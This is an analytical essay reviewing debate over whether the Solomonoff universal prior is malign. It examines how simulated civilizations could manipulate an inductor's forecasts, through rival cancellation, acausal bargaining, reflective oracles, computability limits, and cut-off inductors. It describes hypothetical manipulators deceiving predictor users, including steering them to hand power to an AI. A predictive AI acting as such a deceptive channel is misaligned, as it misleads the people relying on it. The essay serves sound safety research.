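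Take an illustration with invented figures. Manipulators hold 90% of the weight and split evenly, half of them predicting that the next bit is a 1 and half that it is a 0. The intended hypothesis has the other 10% and gives a 1 a probability of 99%. The inductor's forecast for a 1 is

0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.549,

or about 55%. Neither group of manipulators has got its way, but the user has lost a 99% forecast and received something close to a coin toss. Cancellation has removed the bias without restoring the accuracy. A user who simply bets on the likelier outcome still bets correctly. A user who needs to be 90% sure before acting does nothing, which may suit one of the groups very well.

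The even split is also fragile, because it depends on the total weight on each side, not the number of civilizations. Here is the same example with more weight on the manipulators who want a 0 than on those who want a 1.

| Lead of the manipulators who want a 0 | Inductor's probability for a 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 55% |
| 1 bit | 40% |
| 3 bits | 20% |
| 10 bits | 10% |

A lead of about a third of a bit is enough to bring the forecast below 50%. The objection therefore requires the total weights on the two sides to match almost exactly, and nobody has suggested a mechanism that would make them do so. Wei Dai makes a related point in the comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He expects simulators to depart from the real world's physics in many directions, but thinks the inhabitants of the world being simulated would have strong reason to work out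 how those directions are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel.

Xu thinks a close match is unlikely because a single simple world may have most of the influence over any given version of the prior. Civilizations with different values also care about different decisions, so few may be both simple enough to matter and interested in the same decision. This is plausible but not certain, because longer programs each get less weight but are more numerous. If the number of manipulators' programs doubled with each extra bit, every length would contribute the same total weight and no single world would dominate.

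Xu also considers how influence might become concentrated. Manipulators who take over another world could use it to influence the prior again, and so take over more worlds. But a captured world usually needs a longer description than the captors' own, so it adds little to their weight. Xu thinks this process could have quite a strong effect or none at all.

Averaging makes even less sense when the prediction is a long text, such as the conclusions of the person in the sealed room, because two texts can't be averaged. Suppose 100 rival groups each hold 0.9% of the weight and have each prepared a different text, while the intended hypothesis holds 10% and assigns probability 1 to the genuine text. A user who samples from the inductor's probabilities gets a manipulator's text 90% of the time, while a user who takes the single most probable text gets the genuine one.

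So rivalry can protect a careful user, but only under narrow conditions. If the intended hypothesis split its probability evenly among a thousand texts, each would have 0.01%, and the most probable text would come from a manipulator. The protection also disappears if the rival groups agree on one text, which would then have 90%.

### When rivals would tell the truth

Manipulators print the truth whenever they have no interest in a decision, since an error would eliminate them before a decision they do care about. Rivalry gives them another reason to wait before manipulating. In the one-bit example, suppose the user later learns that the bit was a 1. Every hypothesis that predicted a 0 is eliminated, including those of rival manipulators, and the remaining hypotheses have 54.9% of the original weight. A group that printed the truth now has 1.8 times its former share of the total weight.

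A group that expects its rivals to lie today should therefore lie only if today's decision is worth more to it than 1.8 times what its present share would be worth at a later decision. This favours honesty on ordinary decisions, but not on the last important decision or on one whose outcome the user will never check.

Frequent conflict also uses up the manipulators' lead. Each time they split evenly on a bit and the user checks it, their weight relative to the truth halves. A lead of nine to one falls below one to one after four such bits.

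Rivals might also agree to print the truth because they can't find a lie that all of them prefer to it. That would be real protection, but it depends on an agreement, and rivals who can agree on the truth can presumably also agree on a lie when one suits them all.

### Rivals within one world

A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* doubted that the inhabitants of even one world would act together. The commenter argued that intelligent beings care most about what distinguishes them from their neighbours, so trying to control their world's output would most likely lead to an intergalactic war over what to write. Xu replied that such a war is unlikely because of acausal trade (bargaining between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other) and the exponential penalty for length.

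The length penalty can't distinguish between factions in the same world, since they belong to the same program. Their conflict doesn't produce an average either, because a deterministic program prints one definite string. If the factions garble the output by fighting over it, the string fails to match the inductor's data and the program is eliminated. In the programs that survive, one faction won or all the factions reached an agreement, so the manipulation is still unified. War only reduces the manipulators' total weight, by about 10 bits if one civilization in a thousand avoids it.

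Another commenter asked how manipulators would know which way to influence predictions. Many inductors could be considering the same simple world, and an output that helps the manipulators with one might hurt them with another. Xu answered that the manipulators can pick one of these inductors at random, since a hundredth of the resources is better than none. Manipulators also have fewer inductors to consider than the objection suggests, because they begin by reproducing a particular inductor's data. After a million bits, only inductors that have received the same million bits still give weight to their output.

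### Bargaining between worlds

Civilizations in different worlds cannot negotiate, but they have a strong reason to want a deal. In a standard economic model of a contest, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends. Each then spends V(n − 1)/n², so ten rivals together spend 90% of the prize's value fighting over it. If they all spent a hundredth as much, they would divide the prize in the same way and keep nearly all of its value.

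Christiano expects manipulators to see this. In the story he wrote for Cohen, civilizations that realize they are competing mainly with one another bargain early in their history, then use only enough resources to ensure that manipulators as a group outweigh the truth. He had told X4vier that he expected manipulators to use their influence to promote compromise values, and acknowledged that this was a minority view.

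Rival manipulators could make a deal that divides decisions between them instead of splitting influence over each one equally. Suppose one group values control of decision A at 10 and of decision B at 2, and an equal rival has the opposite preferences. If they contest both decisions and split the influence equally, each gets 6. If each gives up the decision it values less, each gets 10. The inductor's users then face united manipulators on both decisions.

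Xu suggests a simpler arrangement, a lottery. If 100 civilizations have equal influence and different preferences, each can take part in a decision with 1% probability. Xu thinks they would stick to the lottery for the reasons behind functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone with the same decision procedure.

If each civilization is a single deterministic program and they draw independently, exactly one takes part about 37% of the time, none does about 37% of the time, and two or more compete in the remaining 26%. A lone participant also has to outweigh the truth by itself. If instead each civilization's weight is spread over many programs with different draws, the inductor's sum over those programs gives the same hundred-way split as before. To avoid this, the civilizations would need a common draw, such as a rule that names one winner from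 the inductor's data, but they would have to agree on that rule without communicating, which is the original problem.

### Whether such bargains would arise

A sceptical commenter in 2018 asked whether anyone had described a set of toy worlds in which acausal trade was rational, let alone one in which coalitions of traders formed. The commenter wanted a model that began with programs nobody had selected for their willingness to trade, perhaps all the programs in some very simple language. Real traders might be rare in such a set, and vastly outnumbered by programs that reasoned badly and "traded" with partners who did not exist. The commenter also asked whether two parties simulating each other would create a regress, with each simulation having to contain another.

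Someone replied with a result by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, that does deal with the regress. In it, two programs can read each other's code, and each has to cooperate or defect. Without running the other program, each searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. If the length limit is high enough, both find such a proof and cooperate.

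The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. Critch showed that the reasoning still works when the programs can search only a limited number of proofs.

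This shows that cooperation is possible without communication or endless simulation, but not that it would be common among manipulators. Critch's programs have the cooperative rule built in, know each other's exact code, and choose between two options. A manipulating civilization would first have to obtain a rival's decision procedure, perhaps by running the rival's world, and an evolved civilization's procedure would probably be hard to prove things about. The parties would also have to choose among many possible compromises, each favouring a different party. No one appears to have supplied the model of unselected programs that the sceptic asked for.

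Other discussions of acausal trade divide in much the same way. A commenter in *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* points out that agents using the decision theories popular in this debate cooperate with copies of themselves but not with everyone, such as DefectBot, a program that always defects. In *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, one participant objects that nobody can know what proportion of other beings would trade. Another replies that traders don't need certainty, and that an advanced civilization could get a good enough estimate by simulating the histories of others or studying the species within its reach. That answer is reasonable for manipulators, who already have to run such simulations to find their targets. Wyeth is more doubtful and lists coordination among the obstacles they face, because manipulators in worlds that allow only computable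 calculations may find it difficult to reason about one another.

Unequal power is a further obstacle. A comment under *Acausal normalcy* argues that the more powerful a being is, the less it gains from cooperating, although uncertainty about its own rank may make it more willing to cooperate. A civilization whose program is 10 bits shorter than its closest rival's has about a thousand times that rival's weight. It might see no need to compromise, but its rivals also couldn't cancel its influence. Bargaining matters most when many civilizations have similar weights, which is also when cancellation would otherwise be most effective.

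A commenter in the 2018 discussion thought a coalition would add little, because the shortest program that prints a string already has a large constant fraction of the combined weight of all the programs that print it. A theorem supports this for programs that print a finite string and stop, though the constant factor between the two weights may be far from negligible. But a coalition can be effective without adding any weight. In the example of the 100 texts, the rivals have 90% of the weight whether or not they agree, but agreement raises the leading false text's share from 0.9% to 90%.

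Coordination would also weaken one defence. Xu suggests that the inductor's users could choose their universal machine based on precise historical data. Manipulators who could not reproduce that history would not know which machine the users had picked. No civilization could then tell whether the prior favoured its own world, and each might lose interest. Xu notes that this assumes the civilizations cannot coordinate. If they can, a coalition of civilizations whose worlds are favoured by many different machines could target the decision together and share the benefits, whichever machine the users picked.

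A compromise among manipulators might be partly good for the people they manipulate. Xu discusses Christiano's desperate plan for humanity to use the universal prior to construct the goals that will govern the entire future. Manipulators would want to control such an important decision, so the goals would probably reflect the values of some simulated world. Xu adds that if manipulators bargain, the goals might also include some fraction of human values.

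### Whether anyone can know what the manipulators want

A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* objected that Christiano's argument wrongly assumes that people who learn they are in a simulation thereby learn something about the simulators' values. The commenter argued that the hypothesis that every possible simulation exists is compatible with simulators having any values, so the discovery gives people no reason to expect interference in one direction instead of another.

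Wyeth replied that he had this problem in mind when he listed coordination among the obstacles. If only one world produced manipulators, Solomonoff induction would predict their values, although this might be hard for an approximation in practice. If many worlds produced manipulators who failed to coordinate, their values might still be similar enough to "push in a common direction".

Wyeth's reply seems the stronger of the two. Someone in a simulation may well be unable to infer who is running it from that fact alone, but the universal prior favours simulators in worlds with short programs. Manipulators are also an unusual group, since they have spread through their world, worked out its physics and decided to spend resources on strangers in another world. The reviewer of Xu's essay calls the study of which civilizations simple worlds produce "metacosmology", and expects that it could estimate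 some overall statistics of their values even if it couldn't determine the details of any one world.

Almost all manipulators would share some aims, such as keeping users' trust in the inductor. One writer on LessWrong suggested that they would also want users to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators value and serves those values. Nobody has shown that manipulators would converge on such a request, but even a weak tendency to do so would be enough to change a forecast. In the one-bit example, the forecast switches from 1 to 0 once about 55% of the manipulators' weight favours a 0.

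## Can computable beings reason about an uncomputable prior?

Manipulators who share an aim still have to find the inductors they want to influence and work out what to send them. In 2024 nostalgebraist argued that they can't do this, because it involves simulating people who use the universal prior. No program can calculate that prior, and the manipulators live inside a program.

Any world where people can use the exact universal prior is uncomputable, so no program can simulate it. People in a computable world can only use a computable substitute. Nostalgebraist assumed that the manipulators would study computable worlds. But Christiano's conclusion is about the universal prior itself, and nobody had explained how knowing about a substitute would help anyone exploit the universal prior. The manipulators' behaviour affects the universal prior because their program is part of it, but Nostalgebraist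 gave two reasons to doubt that it affects the substitute.

### A simulation that falls behind

One reason is speed. Suppose the substitute runs many programs, including the one that contains the manipulators. To watch someone use the substitute, the manipulators simulate that person's world. That simulation includes the substitute, which runs the manipulators' program, in which the manipulators are watching the same person. Each pass through this loop wastes time, because each world also contains galaxies irrelevant to the calculation and the substitute also runs many other programs.

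Suppose the manipulators start their simulation at step T of their own program, and need s steps to move the innermost copy of that program forward by one. When the copy reaches step R, the original has reached step

T + s × R.

Let R be the step at which the user reads the program's output. If s is 1,000, the manipulators see this only after their own program has run for more than 1,000R steps, so the moment they wanted to influence is far in their past. Faster computers would reduce s but never to 1, because a world always contains more than its own simulator.

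Nostalgebraist accepted that manipulators might reason about events beyond the point their simulation had reached. They could guess, for example, that a user who has read a channel once will read it again. Deciding what to write is harder, because they would have to forecast the history of the user's world far beyond that point.

The argument is right that the manipulators can't simulate the whole calculation exactly, but they may not need to. Suppose a user collects data for a year and then runs every program for N steps. Simulating that calculation takes more than N steps, so the manipulators' program, which gets only N steps itself, can't finish in time. Simulating only the year of data collection might take far fewer steps, and it would show the manipulators the data and the decision at stake. They already know what their own program will print because they choose it.

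The problem returns if the user has made predictions before, since those calculations are part of the history. But an inductor that works well has mostly predicted correctly, so a simulation could use the actual outcome in place of each calculation, at least where the prediction didn't affect the outcome. A commenter also suggested that the user's procedure might consist of fairly quick reasoning about the prior, which the manipulators could reproduce without simulating themselves.

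### Slow worlds and practical methods

Nostalgebraist's other reason is that people adopt a prediction method because it is useful, and a useful method has to give answers in time. It would have to stop slow programs eventually. It would probably also give slower programs less weight from the start, so that a user who runs out of time loses only the programs that matter least. Researchers call this a speed prior. In a simple version, each doubling of a program's running time reduces its weight as much as one more bit of length. A program that needs 10^60 steps to produce a civilization is then penalized as if it were log2(10^60), or about 199, bits longer.

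The manipulators' program is short but extremely slow, so it could have a lot of weight in the universal prior and almost none in a practical method. This completes nostalgebraist's dilemma, in which the manipulators can influence the universal prior but can't reason about it well enough to use that influence, and can't influence the practical methods they are able to reason about. One also can't treat a practical method as the ideal plus random error, because it consistently gives slow programs less weight than the ideal does.

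However, a user can take slow worlds seriously without running them. One of nostalgebraist's critics pointed out that people use physical theories that can take very long to compute. Another described an agent that tries to work out which universe it is in. If the agent believes that universes with short programs are more likely, regardless of how long they take to run, it will give slow worlds a high probability for that reason alone. Manipulators could then influence the agent even though nobody had ever simulated those manipulators.

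This reply works only for users who reason about manipulators roughly as Christiano does. A method that just runs programs and adds up their weights would still leave out the slow ones, which might include the intended hypothesis. This complication matters for cut-off inductors.

### Influence without a full simulation

A more general doubt underlies both reasons. If one of the candidates in a search understands the search well enough to steer it, the search seems unnecessary, since one could discard the other candidates and ask this one what the search would have found. Nostalgebraist admitted that this is too strong, because steering a search may take less knowledge than carrying it out. But Christiano's argument needs such a gap between using the prior and understanding it well enough to control it, and nostalgebraist had not seen anyone show that the gap exists.

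A defender of Christiano's argument replied that gaps like this are common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and can exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a copy of the government and hiring copies of the other nine. Another participant objected that the other nine can do the same, so each expert has to reason about all ten unless one is much better than the rest. The defender answered that this is a game in which everyone moves at once and the best player wins, and that people can play such games well even though they have to reason about one another's reasoning.

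Someone else offered an example from geometry in which several people try to find the volume of a pyramid. Each has different measurements and knows what kind of measurements the others have. Anyone skilled at geometry can work out, without modelling anyone's thoughts, who can find the exact volume and who can only give upper and lower limits. The example assumes that everyone is perfectly skilled, because predicting their mistakes would require details of their minds. The example's author thought manipulators might reason about one another similarly, but called this speculative and knew of no proof.

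The universal prior adds up the output of every program, but manipulators who want to change one prediction seem to need much less information. They need the data so far and the users' likely response to each possible answer. One commenter imagined an ordinary world in which an app suddenly appears on a phone and predicts the next bit of any string by the shortest-program rule. Everything in that world is computable except the app's answers. Manipulators could simulate the world up to an important question, insert their own answer, and see what the users do. They could try a million answers this way without calculating the one the app would give. But they would not learn whether their program has enough weight to determine the app's answer.

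Some forms of influence require no knowledge of the inductor. Another commenter imagined that our universe has a very short program and a centre that a rocket can reach. People could leave a plaque there, and anyone in another universe who simulated ours and looked at its centre after a certain very long time would read it. This wouldn't work on an inductor that has already received data, because the plaque would have to begin with exactly those data. So the manipulators still need to simulate the inductor's world up to the prediction, though not the inductor's calculation.

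### Whether a small error changes the answer

The same defender thought it reasonable to ignore the difference between the prior and the manipulators' approximation of it. Competent manipulators would approximate the prior as well as they could, and theorists often learn a lot by treating a good approximation as exact and correcting for the most important differences later.

Nostalgebraist replied with a distinction from applied mathematics. Mathematicians often solve a problem with some small quantity ε set to zero and then ask how the solution changes when ε is small but not zero. In a regular perturbation problem it changes only slightly. In a singular one it changes qualitatively, no matter how small ε is. Two equations illustrate the difference:

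x² + εx − 1 = 0 (regular)

εx² + x − 1 = 0 (singular).

When ε is zero, the regular equation has solutions 1 and −1, and raising ε to 0.001 moves each by about 0.0005. The singular equation has only one solution when ε is zero, which is 1. Raising ε to 0.001 adds a second solution near −1,001, which moves further away as ε gets smaller. Nostalgebraist's own example was the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing, which occupies almost no space but strongly affects how the air and the wing interact.

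Nostalgebraist thought the manipulators' problem was unusual because it involves self-reference. If they could calculate the universal prior exactly, the prior inside their world would be the same as the one outside it, and a single consistent solution would cover every level. If they can only approximate it, their approximation contains worlds whose inhabitants use a rougher one, which contains worlds with a still rougher one, and so on. The result at the top level depends on the whole series, and small errors may build up along it.

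A simple model shows what matters here. Suppose each level adds an error of ε and also inherits a fraction c of the error from the level below. The total error at the top is

ε × (1 + c + c² + c³ + ...).

If c is 1/2, the total is at most 2ε, and treating the approximation as exact does little harm. If c is 1, a thousand levels with errors of 0.001 add up to an error of 1, which makes the approximation useless.

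The defender's main example suggests that c can be small. A chess program that looks ahead has to consider an opponent who is considering the program's replies, and so on. It can't follow this reasoning to the end, but it plays quite well even if it assumes that both sides move at random beyond a certain depth. The same method usually works for games with simultaneous moves too, where the players' reasoning about each other has no natural end. The defender thought the manipulators' problem was probably regular, though not with extreme confidence, and agreed that Christiano's argument would fail if the problem was definitely singular.

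The chess example gives this view some support, but programmers can test a chess program by letting it play, whereas manipulators never find out how an inductor used their output. Nostalgebraist also objected that manipulators have no grounds for assuming a small ε, since the universal prior is uncomputable and no program can approximate it to arbitrary accuracy.

Giving every program access to the exact universal prior doesn't help. The programs would then be more powerful, and the prior over them would no longer be the universal prior. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the general pattern for oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions no computer could answer. If all machines have the same deterministic oracle, the best predictor for those machines requires more than that oracle can provide. A stronger oracle makes that predictor computable,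 but it also creates new machines, and predicting those requires a still stronger oracle.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

The obstacle is that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the argument for this, which Sterkenburg presents in a short form. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, because constructing it only requires running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it. The same construction defeats a deterministic oracle if the machines it predicts can consult it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

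*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the obstacle with an oracle that answers some questions at random. The paper's machines can toss coins and can ask the oracle about any machine that uses it, including themselves. Each question has the form "Is the probability that machine M returns 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random with any odds.

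A machine can query an oracle about whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q is 1 and 1 − q is 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then q is 0 and 1 − q is 1, also a contradiction.
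- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and a q of 1/2 is consistent.

A consistent set of odds like this is a fixed point, meaning that the oracle's answers are still correct after the machines have reacted to them. Fallenstein and her co-authors prove that some oracle is consistent for all machines at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a later version of the proof, which treats each call to the oracle as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, a machine's chance of returning 1 is q times its chance after a yes plus (1 − q) times its chance after a no. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of biases satisfies all these equations at once.

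Fallenstein and colleagues also suggested a version of Solomonoff induction whose hypotheses are machines with such an oracle. The predictor would be a machine of the same kind, so it could predict a world that contains the predictor itself. Christiano co-authored this paper, which came out a year before his blog post. The defender took his co-authorship as a sign that he had seen the problem of self-reference and wanted better ways to reason about it.

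Kusum studies a predictor of this kind. The predictor is one of its own hypotheses, and its total excess loss relative to any other hypothesis is bounded by a constant. Any rule that a machine can compute from the predictor's forecasts is also one of the hypotheses. A hypothesis can therefore look up the predictor's forecasts, copy them until an important moment, and then predict something else.

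Copying alone gains very little influence, though. Suppose such a rule takes 50 bits. While it copies, it gives the data the same probability as the inductor, so its share of the inductor's belief stays at about 2^(−50). A true hypothesis of 1,000 bits starts with a far smaller share, but it gains whenever it predicts better than the inductor, and it can end up with almost all of the belief. To gain influence, manipulators with an oracle would still have to predict the data better than the inductor while it is learning.

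With reflective oracles, an inductor and the worlds it considers can contain each other without contradiction. But this doesn't help Christiano's manipulators, because no computable world contains a reflective oracle. Kusum notes that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no computable way to know how long that takes. An inductor whose hypotheses can consult an oracle also has a different prior from the one Christiano wrote about.

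### Paradox and coordination

Another commenter argued that a reflective oracle would leave manipulators with nothing useful to send. If a civilization can predict an inductor that simulates it, the civilization can learn about its own future and then prevent that future. The commenter compared this to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller kills their grandfather and so is never born.

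Suppose the oracle shows a living grandchild with probability q, and the universe kills the grandfather whenever the oracle shows one. The grandchild then lives with probability 1 − q. These probabilities agree only if q is 1/2, as with the contrary machine above. Half the time the oracle shows a living grandchild and the grandfather dies, and the other half it shows no grandchild and he survives. The overall odds are correct, but each forecast is false. The commenter suspected that a message sent through the universal prior under these conditions would be essentially random bits.

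The difficulty is different if the civilization cooperates with the forecast. Suppose a machine asks the same question as before but now does what the answer suggests, so that it returns 1 with probability q. The oracle is correct if it always answers yes, because the machine then always returns 1, and it is also correct if it always answers no, because the machine then always returns 0. An even chance of either answer is consistent too. The definition does not determine which of these three fixed points the oracle has.

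Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. When players use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Every equilibrium of a game also results from some reflective oracle. For example, if two players each get 2 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B, and nothing when they choose differently, then both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 1/3, which makes A and B equally good for the other. Manipulators who relied on an oracle to decide what to send might end up in any of the three, including one they would all prefer to avoid.

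The defender replied that an oracle can be informative even when there are several fixed points. If manipulators have 2^100 possible actions but only two are fixed points, the oracle reduces 100 bits of uncertainty to one. The sceptic answered that an oracle can give informative forecasts only about matters that don't depend on its answer, but withdrew this after the defender pointed to ordinary games of competition. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. Each firm's best output is half the difference between 12 and the other's output. Each choice depends on the other, but the only equilibrium is for both to produce 4.

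Manipulators usually have no reason to contradict the forecast. They want the inductor to predict their message and users to then act on it. If one message suits them best whatever the inductor predicts, the only fixed point is the one in which they send that message.

The paradox is a better model of the conflict between manipulators and wary users. If users follow a forecast, the manipulators want to lie. If the manipulators lie, users want to ignore the forecast, which makes lying pointless, so the manipulators return to the truth. But the forecasts can still be informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that users gain 1 from following a true forecast, lose 9 from following a false one, and get nothing from ignoring it. Manipulators gain 1 from a lie that users follow, lose 1 from a lie that users ignore, and get nothing from telling the truth. In the only equilibrium, the manipulators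 lie 10% of the time and users follow half of the forecasts. The forecasts are still 90% accurate, although users on average gain nothing from them.

The sceptic and the defender agreed that settling the matter would take a proper mathematical model of manipulators, users and a prior that contains both. The sceptic expected this model to be hard to set up because it would have to describe an impossible situation.

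### Estimates with no known error

Perhaps manipulators could estimate the universal prior from below without an oracle, by running all programs in parallel. One commenter thought such estimates gave a clear sense in which computable beings can use the prior. Nostalgebraist replied that an estimate of this kind might be arbitrarily far off at any finite time, and that no computable method can tell how far.

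Prediction is harder still, because a forecast is a ratio of two such estimates. Suppose that after a day of running programs, the estimated weight is 0.01 for the data followed by a 0 and 0.03 for the data followed by a 1. The forecast for a 1 is then 0.03 / 0.04, or 75%. The next day, a slow program prints a 0 and raises the first estimate to 0.09, so the forecast falls to 0.03 / 0.12, or 25%. Neither estimate became less accurate, but the forecast may have moved towards the correct probability or away from it.

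Sterkenburg proves that no method can approximate the forecasts themselves from below. If one could, a program could use it to generate a sequence. The program writes 1s until the approximation shows that the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2, which must happen eventually because Solomonoff induction learns the sequence that consists only of 1s. The program then writes a 0 and repeats the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so Solomonoff induction should learn it, but its forecast is badly wrong at each of the infinitely many 0s. The forecasts are therefore only limit computable.

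Anyone who wants to act on a forecast must stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. If the rule is uncomputable, the user can't follow it.

Sampling avoids some of these problems. A machine that runs a program made of random coin tosses prints strings with exactly the probabilities that the universal prior gives them. But forecasting the next bit after some data x requires keeping only the runs whose output begins with x. If x has a probability of 2^(−1000), only about one run in 2^1000 is usable.

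These limits matter less to manipulators than to users. The manipulators don't have to calculate how much weight the prior gives to a string. They have to find worlds in which people make important decisions. They can choose programs by coin toss, run each for as long as their computing resources allow, and examine what it simulates. If they stop a program too soon, they miss some targets but don't send a false message to the others. Even if they missed nine tenths of the targets, weighted by the prior, their hypothesis would be only about 3 bits longer on average. They would still have to guess how the inductors in those worlds differ from the ideal, and nobody has worked out how many bits a wrong guess would add.

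## Does the worry carry over to predictors that can be built?

Nobody can run the universal prior, so the inductor's users also have to rely on an approximation. For this reason, several people who take Christiano's argument seriously in theory think the problem it describes is harmless in practice. Charlie Steiner came to this view in 2022, after first doubting that the prior was malign.

### Steiner's estimate

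Steiner had assumed that there were too few simple worlds to manipulate all the complicated ones. He then roughly estimated the program lengths for both kinds of world and changed his mind, with about 85% confidence.

The data in his example are everything a person senses in 80 years, roughly 10^16 bits. An honest program can't describe the Earth directly, because the Earth contains about 10^51 electrons. It can instead simulate the whole universe, which might take a few hundred bits, and then describe the kind of observer to look for. Describing a simple computer might take a few thousand bits, and describing a human about 10^8. The program must also pick out this observer from all others of the same kind, including those in other branches of quantum history, where chance events turned out differently. This probably takes many bits, since a few years of listening to a Geiger counter would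 supply 10^8 random bits.

The manipulators' program needs a universe with a description of similar length, a conspicuous place to write, and a code that picks out the observer from everyone who uses Solomonoff induction. If Solomonoff induction is used only once in the observer's universe, the code is hardly longer than a description of the universe, and the manipulators win easily. If everyone like the observer has used it, the code is as long as the honest program's, and the prediction is probably safe. The first person in a universe to base a crucial decision on an exact inductor is therefore most at risk, especially if they have never heard of the danger.

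The manipulators' advantage may be smaller than this suggests. If the data include Geiger counter clicks, the manipulators have to reproduce those clicks too, and the same experiment produces a different record in each quantum branch.

Steiner nevertheless regards the result as mostly a curiosity, because nobody has an exact inductor and he thinks approximations should avoid the problem. He argues that practical methods, such as training a neural network of fixed size, are unaffected by worlds they can't simulate. He adds that even a system that reasoned about manipulators in the abstract would struggle to work out their influence without running their program and the many others of similar length.

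A commenter questioned the second reason, arguing that an AI designed to expect simple worlds might be able to estimate what their inhabitants would do. Steiner replied that simple laws don't produce simple desires, as humans show. Working out which output would serve those desires is harder still, because most strings of bits have no obvious long-term effect. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bomb built to destroy the universe if the inductor printed a 1. In that case, one might guess that most manipulators would print a 0.

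Such exceptions may be common among the decisions that matter here. The decision to hand power to a particular AI, for example, has large consequences that many manipulators could foresee. The reviewer of Xu's essay expects a powerful AI to reason about possible universes without simulating them precisely. Steiner's first reason applies to people who use a predictor that only runs programs, and his second is a guess about how well future systems will reason.

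### Systems that act on their best guess

Wyeth is more tentative in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. If he had to guess, he would say the prior probably isn't malign in practice, but he is unsure whether the question is purely academic. Any robot would have to use an approximation of the prior, and he leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations.

A commenter there initially argued that if an agent's prior gives some worlds ten times too much weight, civilizations in those worlds can exploit the error, whether or not the prior is Solomonoff's. The commenter later agreed with Wyeth about practice, arguing that a real superintelligence won't be a simple Bayesian reasoner with a fixed prior and fixed goals. The first such systems would rely on rough common sense, as people do, and would ignore these schemes for the same reasons. Later systems might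 adopt a formal method of reasoning, but only after thinking through traps such as malign priors. On this view, the danger is limited to systems that calculate which universe they are probably in and act on the answer without question.

David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes how such a design could fail. Humans must either go to war with aliens or give in to their demands, and they ask a superintelligent predictor which choice their president will approve of in ten years. The humans would almost certainly win the war. But the predictor calculates that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute, whose makers prefer the aliens' values and will show it a satisfied president only if the humans give in. It therefore forecasts approval for giving in, and the humans surrender territory they could have kept.

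Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was asking for a probability. They should have weighted each possibility by what was at stake, because a decision matters far more in the real world, where the future of many planets depends on it, than in a small simulation. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor gives a 99.9% probability to the simulation, where giving in is worth 1 unit, and 0.1% to the real world, where fighting is worth a million. The expected value is then about 1 for giving in and 1,000 for fighting.

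To use this correction, the humans would need separate forecasts for the two cases, because a single figure for the president's approval combines them. Simulators with enormous resources could also offer rewards large enough to compete with the real stakes, though Matolcsi expects decisions in real worlds to matter more overall. He concedes that the problem probably doesn't matter in practice for now, and that truthful predictors are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

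### An inductor with limits on length and time

These arguments depend on what kind of system people build. Another commenter on Wyeth's post proposed studying a cut-off inductor, which considers every program of N bits that finishes within T steps, gives each the same prior weight, and updates on the data as usual.

Giving every N-bit string equal weight still favours simple programs. A program that needs only ℓ bits leaves the other N − ℓ unused, so it appears 2^(N−ℓ) times among the 2^N strings, once for each way of filling the unused bits. Its total weight is therefore 2^(−ℓ), as in the universal prior. If N is 100, a 20-bit program appears 2^80 times and a 30-bit program 2^70 times, a ratio of 1,024 to 1.

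*From SLT to AIT* (2025), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, works out which guarantees survive when there are limits on time and memory. For every program P within the limits,

inductor's total log loss ≤ P's total log loss + length of P in bits.

This is the earlier limit on total error, but with P in place of the true source of the data. If the true source takes too long to run, the inductor is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best fast substitute. If that substitute loses 0.01 bits more per prediction than the true source, the difference reaches 10,000 bits after a million predictions and keeps growing.

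The choice of universal machine also matters more for cut-off inductors than for the full universal prior. An inductor based on one machine can match the predictors of another if it has enough extra time and memory to simulate that machine, and its additional loss is at most the length of the simulator. But two cut-off inductors need not converge on the same predictions, however much data they receive. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this creates a conflict between two standard defences of Solomonoff induction. Defenders answer worries about uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations, and worries about the choice of machine by pointing out that different versions of the prior converge. The approximations need not converge, so someone who relies on the first answer can't also rely on the second.

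### What the time limit leaves in

Another participant pointed out that the time limit will usually rule out our own universe along with the manipulators, because physics takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. If both kinds of program need 10^60 steps and T is 10^30, neither the manipulators nor the intended hypothesis is left.

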